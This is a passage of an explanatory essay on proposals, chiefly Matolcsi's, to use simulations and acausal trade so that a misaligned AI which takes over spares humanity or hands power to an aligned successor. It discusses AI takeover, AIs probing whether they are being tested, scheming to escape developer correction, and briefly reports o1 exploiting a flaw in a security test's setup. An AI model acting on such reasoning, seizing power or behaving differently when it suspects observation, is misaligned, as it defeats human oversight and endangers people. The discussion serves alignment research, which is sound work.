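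Bostrom expects the AI to doubt whether its world is real because a young superintelligence, which has used only a small part of a single planet's resources, takes far less computing power to simulate than one that spans galaxies. A mature civilisation could run a great many simulations of young superintelligences with a tiny fraction of its resources. If even a modest share of mature civilisations did so, a young AI should take seriously the possibility that it was in a simulation.

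Bostrom hopes the AI will cooperate with its makers and not try to escape. Unlike Nelson's proposal, his involves no promises. The AI has to guess what its simulators, if there are any, would reward.

He thinks that whether this restrains an AI depends on what it wants. For example, an AI that values every paperclip it causes to exist might be 99% sure that it is in a simulation where it can make at most a million paperclips. In base reality it could make 10³⁰. The 1% chance that its world is real is worth an expected 10²⁸ paperclips to it, while the 99% chance that it is in a simulation is worth less than a million. It will therefore act almost exactly as if it were certain that its world was real.

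In Bostrom's example, an AI that wants only 45 virtual paperclips can get everything it wants whether it is in a simulation or the real world. If it is 99% sure that it is in a simulation, then 99% of what it stands to gain depends on pleasing the simulators. Bostrom thinks such an AI might choose not to take over even if it were certain to succeed.

Even an AI with linear returns, like the paperclip maximiser, might still accept a deal if humans change two of the terms Bostrom describes. In his version, the AI has to give up its entire conquest to earn the reward, and it has no reason to expect a reward outside the simulation.

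Turchin addresses his article to a "Young AI", one that has begun to improve itself but is not yet superintelligent, and gives it around 40 arguments for keeping humans alive. He asks it to use about a millionth of its resources to imitate a benevolent AI. For an AI that controlled a galaxy, this would be roughly 100,000 stars, far more than it would need just to spare humans. The proposal doesn't depend on anyone building a friendly AI or keeping a promise, because Turchin thinks the mere possibility that someone is watching gives the AI enough reason to behave. The drawback is that the AI has no specific reward to expect.

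### What Matolcsi would have humans do

Suppose humanity aligns a superintelligence and settles a large part of the universe. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* proposes that some people then use a small part of their resources to simulate many societies that are about to build advanced AI. They would wait for an AI to take over each simulated society, then watch how that AI behaved.

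The simulations have to fool an AI that is just smart enough to take over a world and has not yet built anything much smarter than itself. Matolcsi expects computer simulations to be good enough. If they aren't, he would set aside physical planets where life evolves and builds AI under a fake sky, while tiny robots keep watch.

To earn the reward, an AI in a simulation has to do the following.

1. It makes the world stable and prevents anyone from building another dangerous AI, and otherwise does humans no harm.
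2. It changes its own code so that it is committed never to harm humans and to let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It may step in only as far as necessary to stop them from wiping themselves out with some new technology.
3. It makes this change before it becomes much more intelligent or better informed, and so before it could expect to find out whether an advanced civilisation is simulating it.

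If the AI complies, the simulators use their own superintelligence to check that neither the AI nor its successors will ever harm the humans on Earth. Then they reveal themselves, congratulate the AI and give it ten planets in the real universe. It may use them as it likes, within limits such as not torturing sentient beings.

If the AI harms the humans, or starts investigating whether it is in a simulation before it has made a binding commitment, the simulators stop it. They might not switch it off, for ethical reasons, but it would get at most a server to run on.

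Matolcsi accepts that an AI may commit some violence during a takeover, and doubts that the offer could prevent this. If the AI is in base reality, a quicker or surer takeover could be worth the whole universe to it, so it would risk losing a few planets to achieve one.

The scheme works only if the AI commits to sparing the Earth before it expands. It is then free to conquer the rest of the universe. The further it gets, the less plausible it becomes that anyone would simulate a world so large, and eventually the AI will be nearly certain that its world is real. By then it has no selfish reason to spare the Earth, but its earlier commitment still prevents it from doing harm.

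Turchin argues that an AI should spare humans because killing them is irreversible, while an AI that lets them live can still decide to kill them later. Matolcsi, by contrast, wants the AI to give up that option, since humans gain little if they are spared only temporarily.

An AI might prefer to find out whether it is in a simulation before deciding. Under the proposal's rules, it would then get the same result as if it had refused outright. If it is in base reality, it learns that it is safe to take the Earth and does so. If it is in a simulation, the simulators catch it investigating and it loses the ten planets. This assumes that simulators can recognise a test. Matolcsi says they would look for the AI building successors clever enough to see through the deception, expanding far into space, or running calculations that would take a great deal of computing power to simulate. He doubts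 that an AI could do anything that demanding without leaving its planet.

The commitment may be hard to make because the AI has to solve its own version of the alignment problem to bind itself and all its successors reliably. Matolcsi would let it take as long as it needs, and he thinks it would have to solve this problem anyway before it could safely build anything smarter than itself.

### One planet for ten

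Complying costs the AI one planet if its world is real and earns it ten if it is in one of these simulations. For an AI with linear returns, complying is better on average if

10σ > 1 − σ

which means that σ, the probability of being in such a simulation, has to exceed 1/11, or about 9%. If σ is one half, complying is worth four and a half planets on average. With a payment of m planets the threshold is 1/(m + 1), so humans who offered a hundred planets could persuade an AI that put σ at only 1%. The price of one planet leaves out the cost of delay, which Matolcsi would cover with a larger payment.

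The size of the universe doesn't affect the AI's choice, because the AI keeps everything beyond the Earth whether or not it complies. Bostrom's pessimism about AIs with linear returns therefore doesn't apply to this offer. If the simulators instead asked for half of a universe with 4 × 10²² planets and still offered ten planets in return, the AI would agree only if it put the chance that its world was real below about one in 2 × 10²¹.

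The reward also has to be outside the simulation. A paperclip maximiser may not count simulated paperclips as paperclips, so it might have no interest in anything it could win inside the simulation but would still want ten real planets' worth of metal.

How high σ is depends on how many simulations humans run. Let p again be the weight of the worlds humans win, and suppose they run N simulations in each. If the AI counts every place it might be according to its weight, then

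σ = pN / (pN + 1 − p)

The table uses this formula with invented values of p and ten planets for each simulated AI. It gives the smallest number of simulations that makes complying worthwhile, and the number that would make the AI 90% sure it was in a simulation.

| Weight p of worlds humans win | Simulations needed for the AI to gain | Planets paid in total | Simulations needed for σ = 90% | Planets paid in total |
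|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 90 |
| 1/10 | 1 | 10 | 81 | 810 |
| 1/100 | 10 | 100 | 891 | 8,910 |
| 1/1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 8,991 | 89,910 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1 million | about 9 million | about 90 million |

Even if humans win in only one world in a million, 90 million planets is a tiny part of what they own there. Matolcsi also treats ten as a made-up figure. He would let the successful civilisation work out how likely its success had been, then choose the number of simulations and the payment to leave a wide margin.

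It isn't obvious that an AI should simply count its possible locations this way. If the universe is infinite, it contains infinitely many real and simulated AIs, so the AI would need some other way to weigh them against each other. Matolcsi hopes that people will understand this better by the time it matters. If simulations turn out to count for less than physical worlds, he would use physical planets with fake skies instead, because he can't see why those would count for less than Earth.

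### Payment and trickery

Humans in the more successful worlds would compensate the AI for sparing humans in the less successful ones. Matolcsi writes that "there is no clever trick in our proposal", although the post's title suggests that humans would survive by fooling the AI. He explains in a footnote that he took the title's word "bamboozle" from Soares, who uses it for the attempt to confuse an AI with simulations, and that he thought it sounded cool.

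He therefore regards the scheme as acausal trade described in another way, and the formulas bear this out. Putting the expression for σ into the condition 10σ > 1 − σ gives

p × 10N > 1 − p

Here 10N is the number of planets humans give away in each world they win, and the AI gives up one planet in each world it wins. This is the condition for a trade between worlds, p·f > (1 − p)·c, counted in planets instead of shares of a universe.

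The total that humans must offer for the AI to break even does not depend on how many simulations they run. If p is 1/100, that total is 99 planets. Humans could run one simulation and give that AI 99 planets, or run 891 and give each AI a ninth of a planet. The AI would assign a 1% probability to being in a simulation in the first case and 90% in the second, but an AI with linear returns should care only about the total.

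Some commenters thought Matolcsi meant that enough simulations could persuade the AI to act against its own interests. He replies that they misunderstood him and that his offers are meant to leave the AI better off by its own values. He prefers to run many actual simulations because the first AI to take over might not make a trade based only on a prediction of what humans elsewhere would do. Others think the simulations are a distraction.

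Humans can also tell the AI about the plan in advance, which suggests that the plan is not a deception. Matolcsi says his main reason for writing the post was to give an AI evidence that people like us would go through with it. An AI in base reality that reads the post learns that a luckier civilisation, much like the one that built it, would probably have similar ideas.

### Soares's objections

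*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* addresses the objections in Soares's essay one by one. Matolcsi accepts most of them but argues that they apply to worse proposals than his.

Soares argues that an AI could tell a simulation run by present-day humans from the real world. Matolcsi agrees, but the simulators in his proposal own galaxies and have a superintelligence to help them. They could also interfere with what the simulated AI perceives, or even with how it thinks. The AI doesn't know how much computing power exists outside its world, or whether physics works the same way there, so it would struggle to prove that a simulation was impossible.

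He also accepts that humans cannot get half the universe by offering less than half in return, and that they cannot reward the AI out of what it has just given them. To avoid both problems, he has humans ask for one planet and offer more than one, with the reward coming from worlds where humans solved alignment in the ordinary way. The plan would fail on this ground only if humans solved alignment in almost no worlds.

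Soares's objection to threats would apply to Elga's Dr. Evil, whose duplicate faces torture. Nelson's case is less clear. He says he would "punish" the copy by pulling the plug, but if he had never run the scheme, there would have been no copy and nobody in his world would have calculated C. An AI that cares only about C therefore loses nothing in his world if he creates a copy and then switches it off. But an AI that cares what happens to its copies might consider being created and then destroyed worse than never existing.

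Matolcsi wants to rule this out. In his basic proposal, even an AI that refuses can expect a safe retirement on a server, and he wants every simulated AI to be better off for having been created. His reasons are partly moral, but he also doesn't want an AI to classify the offer as a threat and ignore it on principle. He seems to succeed when the offer is compared with what the AI would have had if humans had left it alone, because in the worlds that humans win, a paperclip maximiser would otherwise get nothing.

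Soares grants that some copies of any agent are probably in simulations, but sees no particular reason why the simulators would reward an AI for being nice to "the monkeys". Matolcsi considers this the closest Soares's essay comes to a real counterargument. He replies that the AI will think about who would want to simulate Earth just before a takeover. The descendants of people who lived through that period are an obvious candidate, and he thinks they have at least as good a reason to run such a simulation as an AI that won.

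This reply can still work if some of the simulators don't care whether humans are spared. Suppose half of the simulations the AI might be in are run by humans who reward compliance with ten planets, and the other half by simulators who give the AI nothing whatever it does. Complying is then the better choice if 5σ exceeds 1 − σ, so the threshold rises from 1/11 to 1/6. The other simulators would matter much more if they rewarded AIs for killing people, or if so many different simulators were plausible that the AI had no idea what any of them wanted. Matolcsi admits that he can't rule out the second possibility, though he thinks it unlikely.

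Soares also argues that people don't know how to specify what they want precisely enough for an alien mind to build it. This is a serious problem for anyone who asks the AI for half the universe. Matolcsi asks only that the AI leave people alone, and he expects it to work out what would earn the reward, much as it learned during training to predict which answers people would approve of. He grants that this is a harder prediction, because the AI has never met its simulators. But a rough understanding is enough, because he isn't asking it to create the best possible future.

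In the comments under his essay, Soares raises further problems with payment from other branches. He calculates that if victory would have required 75 quantum events to go the right way, each with even odds, everything the survivors own would barely buy a single star for the losers. Matolcsi doubts that the odds are nearly this bad. He also sees no reason to count only branches that split off from the present moment, since branches that split off 200 years ago could also pay. So could any civilisation similar enough to ours that his writing the proposal is evidence that someone there would carry it out.

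Matolcsi also suggests two ways to make the AI's decision depend less on humanity's chance of solving alignment. Some of the simulated societies could be even more disorganised than ours, so an AI that took over a hopeless civilisation would suspect that better-prepared ones existed elsewhere. In other simulations, the reachable universe could be much smaller than the real one. An AI that took over a world like ours would then have to consider that the universe outside the simulation might be vastly larger, so even a tiny fraction of it would be worth having.

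Another problem Soares raises is that misaligned AIs will want many different things. Perhaps humans survive in 1% of branches, while AIs make paperclips in another 1%, giant gold obelisks in another 1%, and so on. The survivors would find it hard to work out what killed their counterparts, and they would have too many AIs to compensate. In a simulation the first difficulty disappears, because the AI being compensated is present and can use its planets for whatever it likes.

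The second part doesn't increase the number of planets humans must give, at least if all the AIs are equally likely. Suppose there are 99 kinds of AI, each of which wins 1% of the branches, and humans win the remaining 1%. Humans simulate the creation of AIs often enough to get a fair sample of their goals and divide the planets they give accordingly, so each kind gets 1/99 of the total. Each kind gives up one planet in the 1% of branches that it wins, so it gains if its share exceeds one planet. Humans therefore have to give slightly more than 99 planets, the same number as if a single kind of AI had won all 99% of the branches. Matolcsi gives the argument in general terms and says he is a little worried about getting it wrong, in which case he would go back to thinking in terms of simulations.

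Soares's last objection is that the survivors might prefer to use their planets for themselves. Matolcsi answers that the people who care about the trade can fulfil it from their own share, provided they end up with one.

### Duties to the people and AIs in the simulations

A faithful simulation of a world on the brink of takeover might contain billions of people, and some of the AIs that take over will treat them badly. Matolcsi proposes a rule that anyone who runs such simulations should ensure that everything they bring into existence ends up glad to have been created.

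Matolcsi would prefer that no simulated human or animal be a victim. They could be philosophical zombies, which behave exactly like conscious beings but have no experiences, or consenting actors from outside the simulation could play them. If the simulators can't do this without the AI noticing, he would give the people in the simulation an afterlife good enough that even those who had suffered badly would be grateful for their lives. He favours actors because not everyone thinks later happiness can make up for every harm, and because it may be hard to guarantee gratitude while respecting people's free will.

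Zombies would be no use if the AI could spot them. Matolcsi assumes it can't, since each of us knows only from the inside that we are conscious. But on some views of the mind, anything that works the way a human brain does is conscious. If one of these views is correct, only conscious brains could fool an AI that studied them closely, and the simulators would have to rely on actors or an afterlife.

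An actor can't play the AI itself, because the point is to see what the AI would do. The simulators also can't create only AIs without experiences, because a conscious AI in base reality could then infer from its own consciousness that its world was real, and it would be free to kill everyone. The simulators therefore have to create AIs that may be able to suffer, including some that will refuse the offer. Matolcsi thinks such an AI should end up satisfied that it existed, though the simulators need not always grant it eternal life.

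If an AI knows that simulators keep to some moral limit, it can use that knowledge to help work out whether it is in a simulation. Matolcsi gives the example of an AI that is constantly miserable because most of the universe isn't made of paperclips, but that doesn't want to be shut down because it still hopes to change this. No decent civilisation would create such a being in a simulation, so if one existed in base reality, it could work out that it wasn't being simulated and do as it pleased.

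The simulators could prevent this by creating a few miserable AIs, but Matolcsi rejects the idea. He thinks the rule against creating lives that will never be grateful matters more, and he considers such an AI unlikely. Another AI might try to exploit the rule by creating a hopelessly miserable being to see whether anyone intervened. The simulators would treat this as testing for a simulation and stop it before the being existed.

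Matolcsi is less sure about altering a simulated AI's thoughts. The simulators could make the AI wrongly conclude that humans had almost no chance of solving alignment. A real AI that reached the same conclusion would then have reason to doubt its own estimate. He feels conflicted about whether it is acceptable to do this to a mind the simulators have created, and thinks the scheme can probably work without it.

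### AIs with goals that humans could not support

The examples so far have involved an AI that wants something harmless, such as paperclips. Matolcsi thinks it fairly plausible that an AI trained on human writing would have strong preferences about people or other sentient beings, and that humans would object to some of these preferences. He would still give planets to an AI that wanted to fill them with rats on heroin. But some AIs would do such terrible things with ten planets that giving them any would be an atrocity.

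Other AIs might want something for the particular humans in their own world that would take away those humans' freedom. Even if it were acceptable to grant this, the reward might be worthless, because an AI that cared about these people could lose interest on learning that they had been zombies or actors.

Matolcsi promises to negotiate in such cases. If the AI bound itself to leave humans alone, the simulators would look for an arrangement that the AI valued as much as its original plans for ten planets and that people found morally acceptable. For example, an AI whose great joy is fox-hunting might get 30 planets instead of ten if it agreed to hunt robot foxes, which it would find less authentic but still enjoy. This would be a fair exchange if the AI valued a planet of robot foxes a third as much as a planet of real ones.

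The simulators may not find an equivalent, in which case the AI will expect a smaller reward. If the best acceptable arrangement is worth only a tenth of a planet to the AI, σ has to exceed 10/11 for complying to be worthwhile. If no acceptable arrangement is worth anything to it, no value of σ is high enough, and Matolcsi expects it to destroy the Earth.

An AI with horrible goals would also do horrible things with the rest of the universe. Matolcsi therefore suggests a larger deal, in which the AI gives up whatever humans find most objectionable and gets much more than ten planets in return. Total utilitarians have little reason to give up resources to spare one planet, but they would have a strong reason to contribute to this deal. However, if humans were known to offer the most to the AIs with the worst goals, an agent that expected to bargain with them might benefit from acquiring such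 goals, much as gangs would come more often to a baker who paid them.

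## Asking an AI that wants to survive to hand over power

Ten planets for one is a good trade for an AI that wants planets, but an AI that only wants to survive has little use for them. Matolcsi thinks humans could get much more than the Earth from such an AI. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, under the heading "Can we get more than this?", he considers an AI that cares only about its own survival, about protecting its reward signal (the score that its training taught it to raise), or about finishing a hard but limited task. He asks this AI to give up power altogether, and also says what it would get for merely sparing people.

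### Certain survival, a coin flip, or worse

The simulators again run worlds on the brink of takeover. If they see that a young AI already knows its goals, and that these goals are limited in one of the ways above, they use a separate set of rewards.

1. The AI builds a successor that is aligned with humanity and gives it power. It may design the successor to protect it and to leave it enough room for its task. The simulators then guarantee that the AI survives indefinitely, or that it completes the task.
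2. The AI keeps power but binds itself to leave humans safe and free on Earth. The simulators flip a coin to decide whether it survives or they turn it off.
3. The AI does neither and harms people unnecessarily. It gets at most a 25% chance of survival.

If an AI that wants to survive hands over power in base reality, it lives on in a small protected part of the universe while the successor runs everything else for humans. It loses very little of what it wants, and Matolcsi considers this only marginally worse for the AI than ruling the universe itself. A paperclip maximiser would lose nearly everything it wants in the same handover.

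In the basic proposal, an AI that spares humans gets the full ten planets. Here it gets only a coin flip for survival, because if sparing people guaranteed its survival, it would gain nothing more by handing over power. An AI that refuses keeps some chance of survival, so that it too benefits from having been created.

He adds a rule for AIs that never try to take over. Without it, an AI that didn't want its developers to change its goals might do better to escape, seize power and then hand it back than to let them correct it. Under the rule, if a highly capable AI in a simulation deliberately decides not to scheme and lets its training align it, the simulators save a copy from before its old values disappeared. They later revive this copy outside the simulation and reward it at least as well as an AI that seized power and then handed it back. An AI outside a simulation can't count on the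 same treatment unless its developers also keep a copy.

### How sure the AI must be that it is in a simulation

Some invented figures show how much more the larger demand depends on the AI's doubts. Let s be the probability that the AI is in one of these simulations, and h its chance of surviving a handover in base reality. Let e be the small risk that sparing humans adds there, for example because they might build a rival AI. An AI in base reality that refuses both demands survives for certain. Its overall chances of survival are then

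- handover: s + (1 − s)·h
- sparing: 0.5·s + (1 − s)·(1 − e)
- refusal: 0.25·s + (1 − s)

Handing over power beats sparing humans roughly when 0.5·s exceeds (1 − s)(1 − h), ignoring the tiny e. Sparing humans beats refusing when 0.25·s exceeds (1 − s)·e. If h is 0.9 and e is 0.001, the AI should refuse when s is below about 0.4%, spare humans when s is between about 0.4% and 17%, and hand over power when s is higher.

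| Probability s of being in a simulation | Survival after handover | Survival after sparing | Survival after refusal | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90.0% | 99.85% | 99.93% | Refusal |
| 1% | 90.1% | 99.4% | 99.3% | Sparing |
| 10% | 91.0% | 94.9% | 92.5% | Sparing |
| 20% | 92.0% | 89.9% | 85.0% | Handover |
| 50% | 95.0% | 75.0% | 62.5% | Handover |

The threshold for a handover depends heavily on h. If h is 0.99, the AI needs to put s at only about 2%, but if h is 0.5, it needs to put s at 50%. An AI that has already taken over designs the successor itself, so unlike an AI that receives an offer before a takeover, it doesn't have to trust a company's promise or a future court. But it must get the design right the first time, because it can't correct a mistake after the handover.

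The AI also has to work out what "aligned with humanity" means. Matolcsi says he has no clear answer, but he expects humanity's successful descendants to have one, and he expects an AI capable of taking over the world to predict what they would reward. Soares's objection about specifying human values is stronger here than against the request to spare people. Suppose the AI has an 80% chance of building a successor that satisfies the simulators, and they treat a failed attempt the same as sparing humans. Handing over power then gives the AI a 90% chance of survival in a simulation, and the threshold rises from 17% to 20%.

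Asking for a handover also makes it a little harder to get the AI to spare humans. If sparing humans guaranteed the AI's survival in the simulation, it would do so once s passed about 0.13%. If sparing them earns only a 50% chance of survival, s must pass about 0.4%. Humans who expect the handover request to fail would do better to offer guaranteed survival for sparing them.

### Other bidders for the same universe

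When Matolcsi wrote the proposal, he saw one alternative to a handover. The AI could conquer the universe, run many simulations of its own early life, and let every copy survive. An AI that intended to do this could reason that it was probably one of those copies and had nothing to fear from taking over. Matolcsi says he doesn't know whether an AI would prefer this to handing over power.

Suppose that humans elsewhere run nine simulations for every real AI in this position. With the figures above, handing over power gives the AI a 99% chance of survival, and refusing gives it 32.5%. Now suppose the AI plans to run 1,000 copies of itself if it keeps the universe. It could then be in any of 1,010 places, and it survives in all 1,000 of its own simulations. Its chance of survival if it refuses rises to about 99.3%, so handing over power is no longer its best choice.

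Sparing humans does better still, at about 99.6%. The AI can keep the universe, run its copies and leave the Earth alone. In the nine human simulations, sparing people raises the expected number of survivors by 2.25, while in base reality it lowers the expected number by a thousandth. Adding more copies doesn't change either figure, so sparing humans remains better than refusing however many the AI runs. Matolcsi makes this argument without the numbers. He thinks sparing humans remains worthwhile even if the AI rejects the handover, because it requires the AI to give up very little and greatly improves its prospects if humans are simulating it.

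Another civilisation could make the same offer as humans, promising the AI survival if it builds a successor that serves beings on some distant planet. The AI has only one universe to hand over, so if these beings run ten times as many simulations as humans do, it should give power to the successor that serves them. Humans and their rivals could then keep adding simulations to outbid each other. A commenter on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* expects this competition to continue until winning another share of the AI's resources takes resources worth as much as the share itself. Humans might still trade with whoever ended up with the AI's resources, but they wouldn't get a universe in exchange for just keeping one AI alive.

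*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* compares AIs that developers still control to hungry dogs, which will work for food only if they think doing what the trainer asks is the best way to get it. The comparison also fits an AI that has taken over and wants to survive, because it may have ways to survive other than handing over power, such as dealing with rival simulators or running copies of itself.

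Competition from other bidders is much less of a problem for the smaller request, that the AI spare humans. An AI could give a rival bidder the rest of the universe and still leave the Earth to humans, unless that bidder wanted the Earth in particular.

### An AI that doesn't count its copies

The thresholds above assume that the AI tries to maximise the chance that it survives in whichever world it is in. Matolcsi accepts that the handover proposal relies on the AI not following updateless decision theory. Running more copies of an updateless AI in one world wouldn't give that world more weight in the AI's choice of policy.

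Suppose such an AI wants to survive in as large a share of worlds as it can, and counts each world once. Its decision then depends on p, the weight of the worlds that humans win. If p is 10%, the AI refuses to hand over power because 10% is below the 17% threshold, and running a million simulations instead of one doesn't change that. It still has reason to spare people, because 10% is far above the 0.4% threshold for sparing them.

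Even if p were a third, the AI could probably do better by offering many civilisations small shares of its universe, each in return for protecting a copy of it. Matolcsi grants that, under most precise accounts of what the AI wants, giving everything to humans would be a mistake. Ryan Greenblatt warns that AIs that care about simulations in the way the proposal requires might get "mugged for all their stuff", and humans would be only one of many groups that could do this.

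Soares raises his objection to threats again for an AI that cares about its own experience, averaged over all the places where it exists. He says such an AI would see the offer as a threat and ignore it.

If nobody ran any simulations, a victorious AI would be certain to survive. If s is 50%, its best option, a handover, gives it only a 95% chance. An AI that cares about its chance of survival is therefore worse off because of the simulations, however generous the simulators are to the copies that comply. But an AI that counts its total surviving copies is better off, because even a copy with a 25% chance of survival would otherwise never have existed. Matolcsi evidently has something like this second way of counting in mind when he says that his AIs profit from their creation.

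An AI that averages might also dismiss the coin flip for sparing humans as a threat, because it leaves the AI with a 75% chance of survival at the same s. Guaranteeing the AI's survival in return for sparing humans would raise that chance to 99.95%, so the smaller request looks much less threatening when humans make it without the larger one.

Matolcsi replies that there is a decent chance the first AI to take over will follow something like causal decision theory, which he considers very common among people. A commenter disagrees, pointing to how people naturally respond to threats. Matolcsi also suggests that humans might be the first simulators such an AI thinks of, and so could get concessions before it makes other ill-advised deals, but he later says this seems less likely.

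Soares objects to relying on mistakes of this kind. If a plan works only on an AI that is foolish in one particular way, someone has to make sure that the AI is foolish in that way and stays so. He doesn't see why this would be easier than aligning the AI.

Matolcsi now expects the handover proposal to fail. He left it in the post because he doesn't think it's extremely unlikely that humans will get an AI it would work on. He hasn't backed away from the proposal to ask an AI to spare humans, because he thinks it makes sense even for an updateless AI that trades based on predictions instead of simulations.

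### Christiano's test for a good successor

Christiano had considered a different use of simulations in *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018). He asked which unaligned AIs would make good successors to humanity. In one scheme, which he calls an implausible way to build AI, people simulate the Earth and keep restarting the simulation until evolution produces a civilisation, which serves as the AI. Shortly before it reaches our level of maturity, they show it the real world and give it control.

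Christiano thinks an AI civilization might face fewer dangers than we do. It would live on computers, so an ecological disaster would threaten it much less. Its members would think much faster than we do, which would make it easier for them to keep up with any AI they built.

People would first test whether the civilisation would do the same in their place. They would make it choose between giving control to minds it had simulated and risking its own extinction, and would release it only if it was willing to give up control. They have a selfish reason to go through with this, because they might themselves be simulated minds taking the same test. In that case, being willing to hand over control could earn them control of a larger world. They also have a moral reason, since under the golden rule they should treat the simulated civilisation as they would want their own simulators to treat them.

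People have to check whether a civilisation is generous, and also whether it would test its own successors and those successors would do the same. A civilisation that would give control to anyone is a bad choice, because it might pass the world on to someone who gives nothing back. One suggested rule is to release each civilisation with a probability equal to the chance that it would run the same scheme.

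That chance is hard to estimate. The civilisation would need to run simulations of its own that take a lot of computing power, and the testers would not have enough to reproduce them all. They could show the civilisation faked results instead and see how it reacted, but it might realise it was being tested and behave well only until it had control. That deception would do much more harm than a similar one in Matolcsi's scheme, where an AI that fooled the simulators would gain only its own survival.

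Soares's human let an AI out of a box on a guess. Christiano's test tries to avoid this by making the decision to release the civilisation depend on how it was going to behave. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, which later discussed his essay, notes that Christiano still prefers an aligned AI. His main reason is that an aligned AI preserves people's options.

The test gives an AI that has already taken over little reason to return power to humans, because it rewards the AI for cooperating with minds it creates, which don't include humans. The AI could pass by handing the universe to a civilisation it simulates and still leave humanity with nothing.

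## What leaving humans alive would cost the AI

Before an AI accepts anything in return for sparing humans, it has to work out what it would lose by doing so. Matolcsi's basic offer is based on a loss of one planet, but an AI that wants the Earth as its first industrial base would lose far more. That AI might do best to turn the whole planet into a factory for probes to settle other galaxies, which would probably leave the Earth uninhabitable. If it spared people, it would give up the Earth's matter and sunlight, start expanding later, and leave people or another AI more time to threaten it before it was secure.

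### The planet and its sunlight

The Earth is a tiny part even of the solar system. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light years of us, and an AI might want all of that mass to build computers. If it wanted the Sun's mass, leaving a gap in its solar collectors wouldn't be enough to spare people. It would have to leave the whole star alone or light the Earth some other way. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the notes on fatalities published by Redwood Research, estimates that even a whole star would be far less than 10⁻²⁰ of the AI's eventual resources.

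Sparing humans would take little of the AI's energy, but that doesn't give it a reason to spare them, as Yudkowsky's comparison with Bernard Arnault's fortune shows. The AI will leave a gap in its solar collectors only if it wants something that depends on the gap. If it did want people alive, it could sustain them with a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth, since a human body uses about 100 watts and everyone together uses about 800 gigawatts.

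Yudkowsky also explains why he doesn't expect AIs to stop at a few gigawatts. If a company built an AI that wandered off into the woods with one solar panel, the company would call it a failure and build another. Training on harder and harder problems also favours persistence. For example, in a 2024 security test, OpenAI's model o1 was supposed to break into software that had failed to start. It found a second flaw in the test setup, started the software itself and made it output the answer. Even a lazy AI might build a hard-working one to serve it, because that could take the least effort. If so, an AI that wants only to survive might still build something that takes all the sunlight.

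Yudkowsky shows that an AI won't give sunlight away for nothing, but his argument doesn't cover an AI that gets something in return from outside its world. He considers humans offering only their work, which a superintelligence could replace using fewer resources. It would have no other way to get planets in a world where humans won, because it can't seize them and nobody in its own world can trade them. A paperclip maximiser that expected to receive such planets would have a reason to let sunlight reach humans even if it didn't care about them.

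### The cost of starting later

The AI would lose far more from delay than from giving up the planet. Because the universe is expanding, galaxies at the edge of the reachable region keep moving too far away for a probe from Earth to ever reach. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* cites the philosopher Toby Ord for the rate of loss, which is about three galaxies per year of delay, or one part in five billion of the reachable universe. These figures are consistent if there are about 15 billion reachable galaxies. If each has 100 billion stars, the AI loses nearly 10,000 stars every second. The ten planets in Matolcsi's basic offer wouldn't make up for a thousandth of a second of delay.

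The AI loses more by delaying if aliens are also expanding towards us, because they will take whatever it doesn't reach first. Matolcsi argues that the nearest aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, since they would otherwise have conquered the Earth already. He concludes that a year's delay loses the AI at most one part in a hundred million of what it could otherwise reach.

That limit may be slightly too low. Suppose the AI leaves Earth at the same time as aliens set out from 100 million light years away, both at nearly the speed of light. They meet in the middle, which becomes the boundary between them. If the AI leaves a year late, the boundary moves half a light year towards Earth, which is one hundred-millionth of the AI's distance to it. With aliens in every direction, the volume inside the boundary shrinks by three times that fraction, or about one part in 33 million.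 With aliens on one side only, the loss is smaller.

The table applies Matolcsi's two yearly rates to other lengths of delay.

| Delay | Galaxies lost to expansion | Share lost without rival aliens | Share lost with rival aliens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | a quarter of one | 1 in 60 billion | 1 in 1.2 billion |
| 1 year | 3 | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 100 million |
| 3 years | 9 | 1 in 1.7 billion | 1 in 33 million |
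| 10 years | 30 | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 10 million |

The length of the delay is harder to estimate. Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth livable would slow the AI by closer to a month than a year, or by hours or days if the people who expect AI to advance extremely fast are right. This fits his estimate that killing humans gains an AI between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources, which at Ord's rate is equivalent to avoiding a delay of between just under two days and five years.

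Greenblatt distinguishes between keeping people alive and keeping the Earth as it is. To keep people alive, the AI could build at full speed until it had enough industry to make shelters, pause while it moved everyone into them, and then finish wrecking the planet. He expects the pause to last less than a year and probably less than a month. To leave the Earth intact, the AI would have to do more of its building in space, which he thinks would delay it by less than three years and probably less than one. Sparing humans, in the sense of leaving them free on Earth, requires this longer delay, and he estimates that the AI would give up around a billionth of its resources by accepting it.

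Matolcsi would be surprised if the delay were longer than a year, so he estimates that the AI would lose one part in a hundred million. He also expects that people could offer it close to one part in ten million in return. The figures range from a billionth to a ten-millionth partly because they measure different things. Greenblatt's billionth is what the AI would lose without competition from aliens, Matolcsi's hundred-millionth allows for that competition, and the ten-millionth is roughly what humans might offer so that the AI gains from the deal. In the simulations, humans would ask how much each AI expected to lose and promise it significantly more.

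The AI might also lose nothing by the delay. A careful AI wouldn't launch probes to distant galaxies until it was sure that it could keep them loyal, and Matolcsi expects that problem to take some time to solve. If solving it and building an industrial base on Mars each take two years, the AI can do both at once and launch as soon as it would have from a ruined Earth. Another commenter suggests using the Moon, Mercury and the asteroids, where weak gravity and the lack of an atmosphere make it easy to launch material.

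These figures assume a patient AI. An AI that valued each year's results 10% less than the previous year's would lose about 0.8% of everything it cared about by waiting a month, which is roughly eight million times as much as a billionth. Redwood Research lists impatience among the reasons a slight motive to keep humans alive might not be enough. But an impatient AI would also have less to gain from a slow takeover and more reason to accept a deal from humans beforehand.

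Competition between AIs could increase what an AI loses by sparing humans just as sharply. Suppose two AIs have equal amounts of industry and each doubles its own every month. If one pauses for a month to protect people, its rival ends up with twice as much industry, and its own share of the total falls from a half to a third. Both would lose little if they paused together, but each would have to trust the other to do it.

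### The danger of leaving people alive

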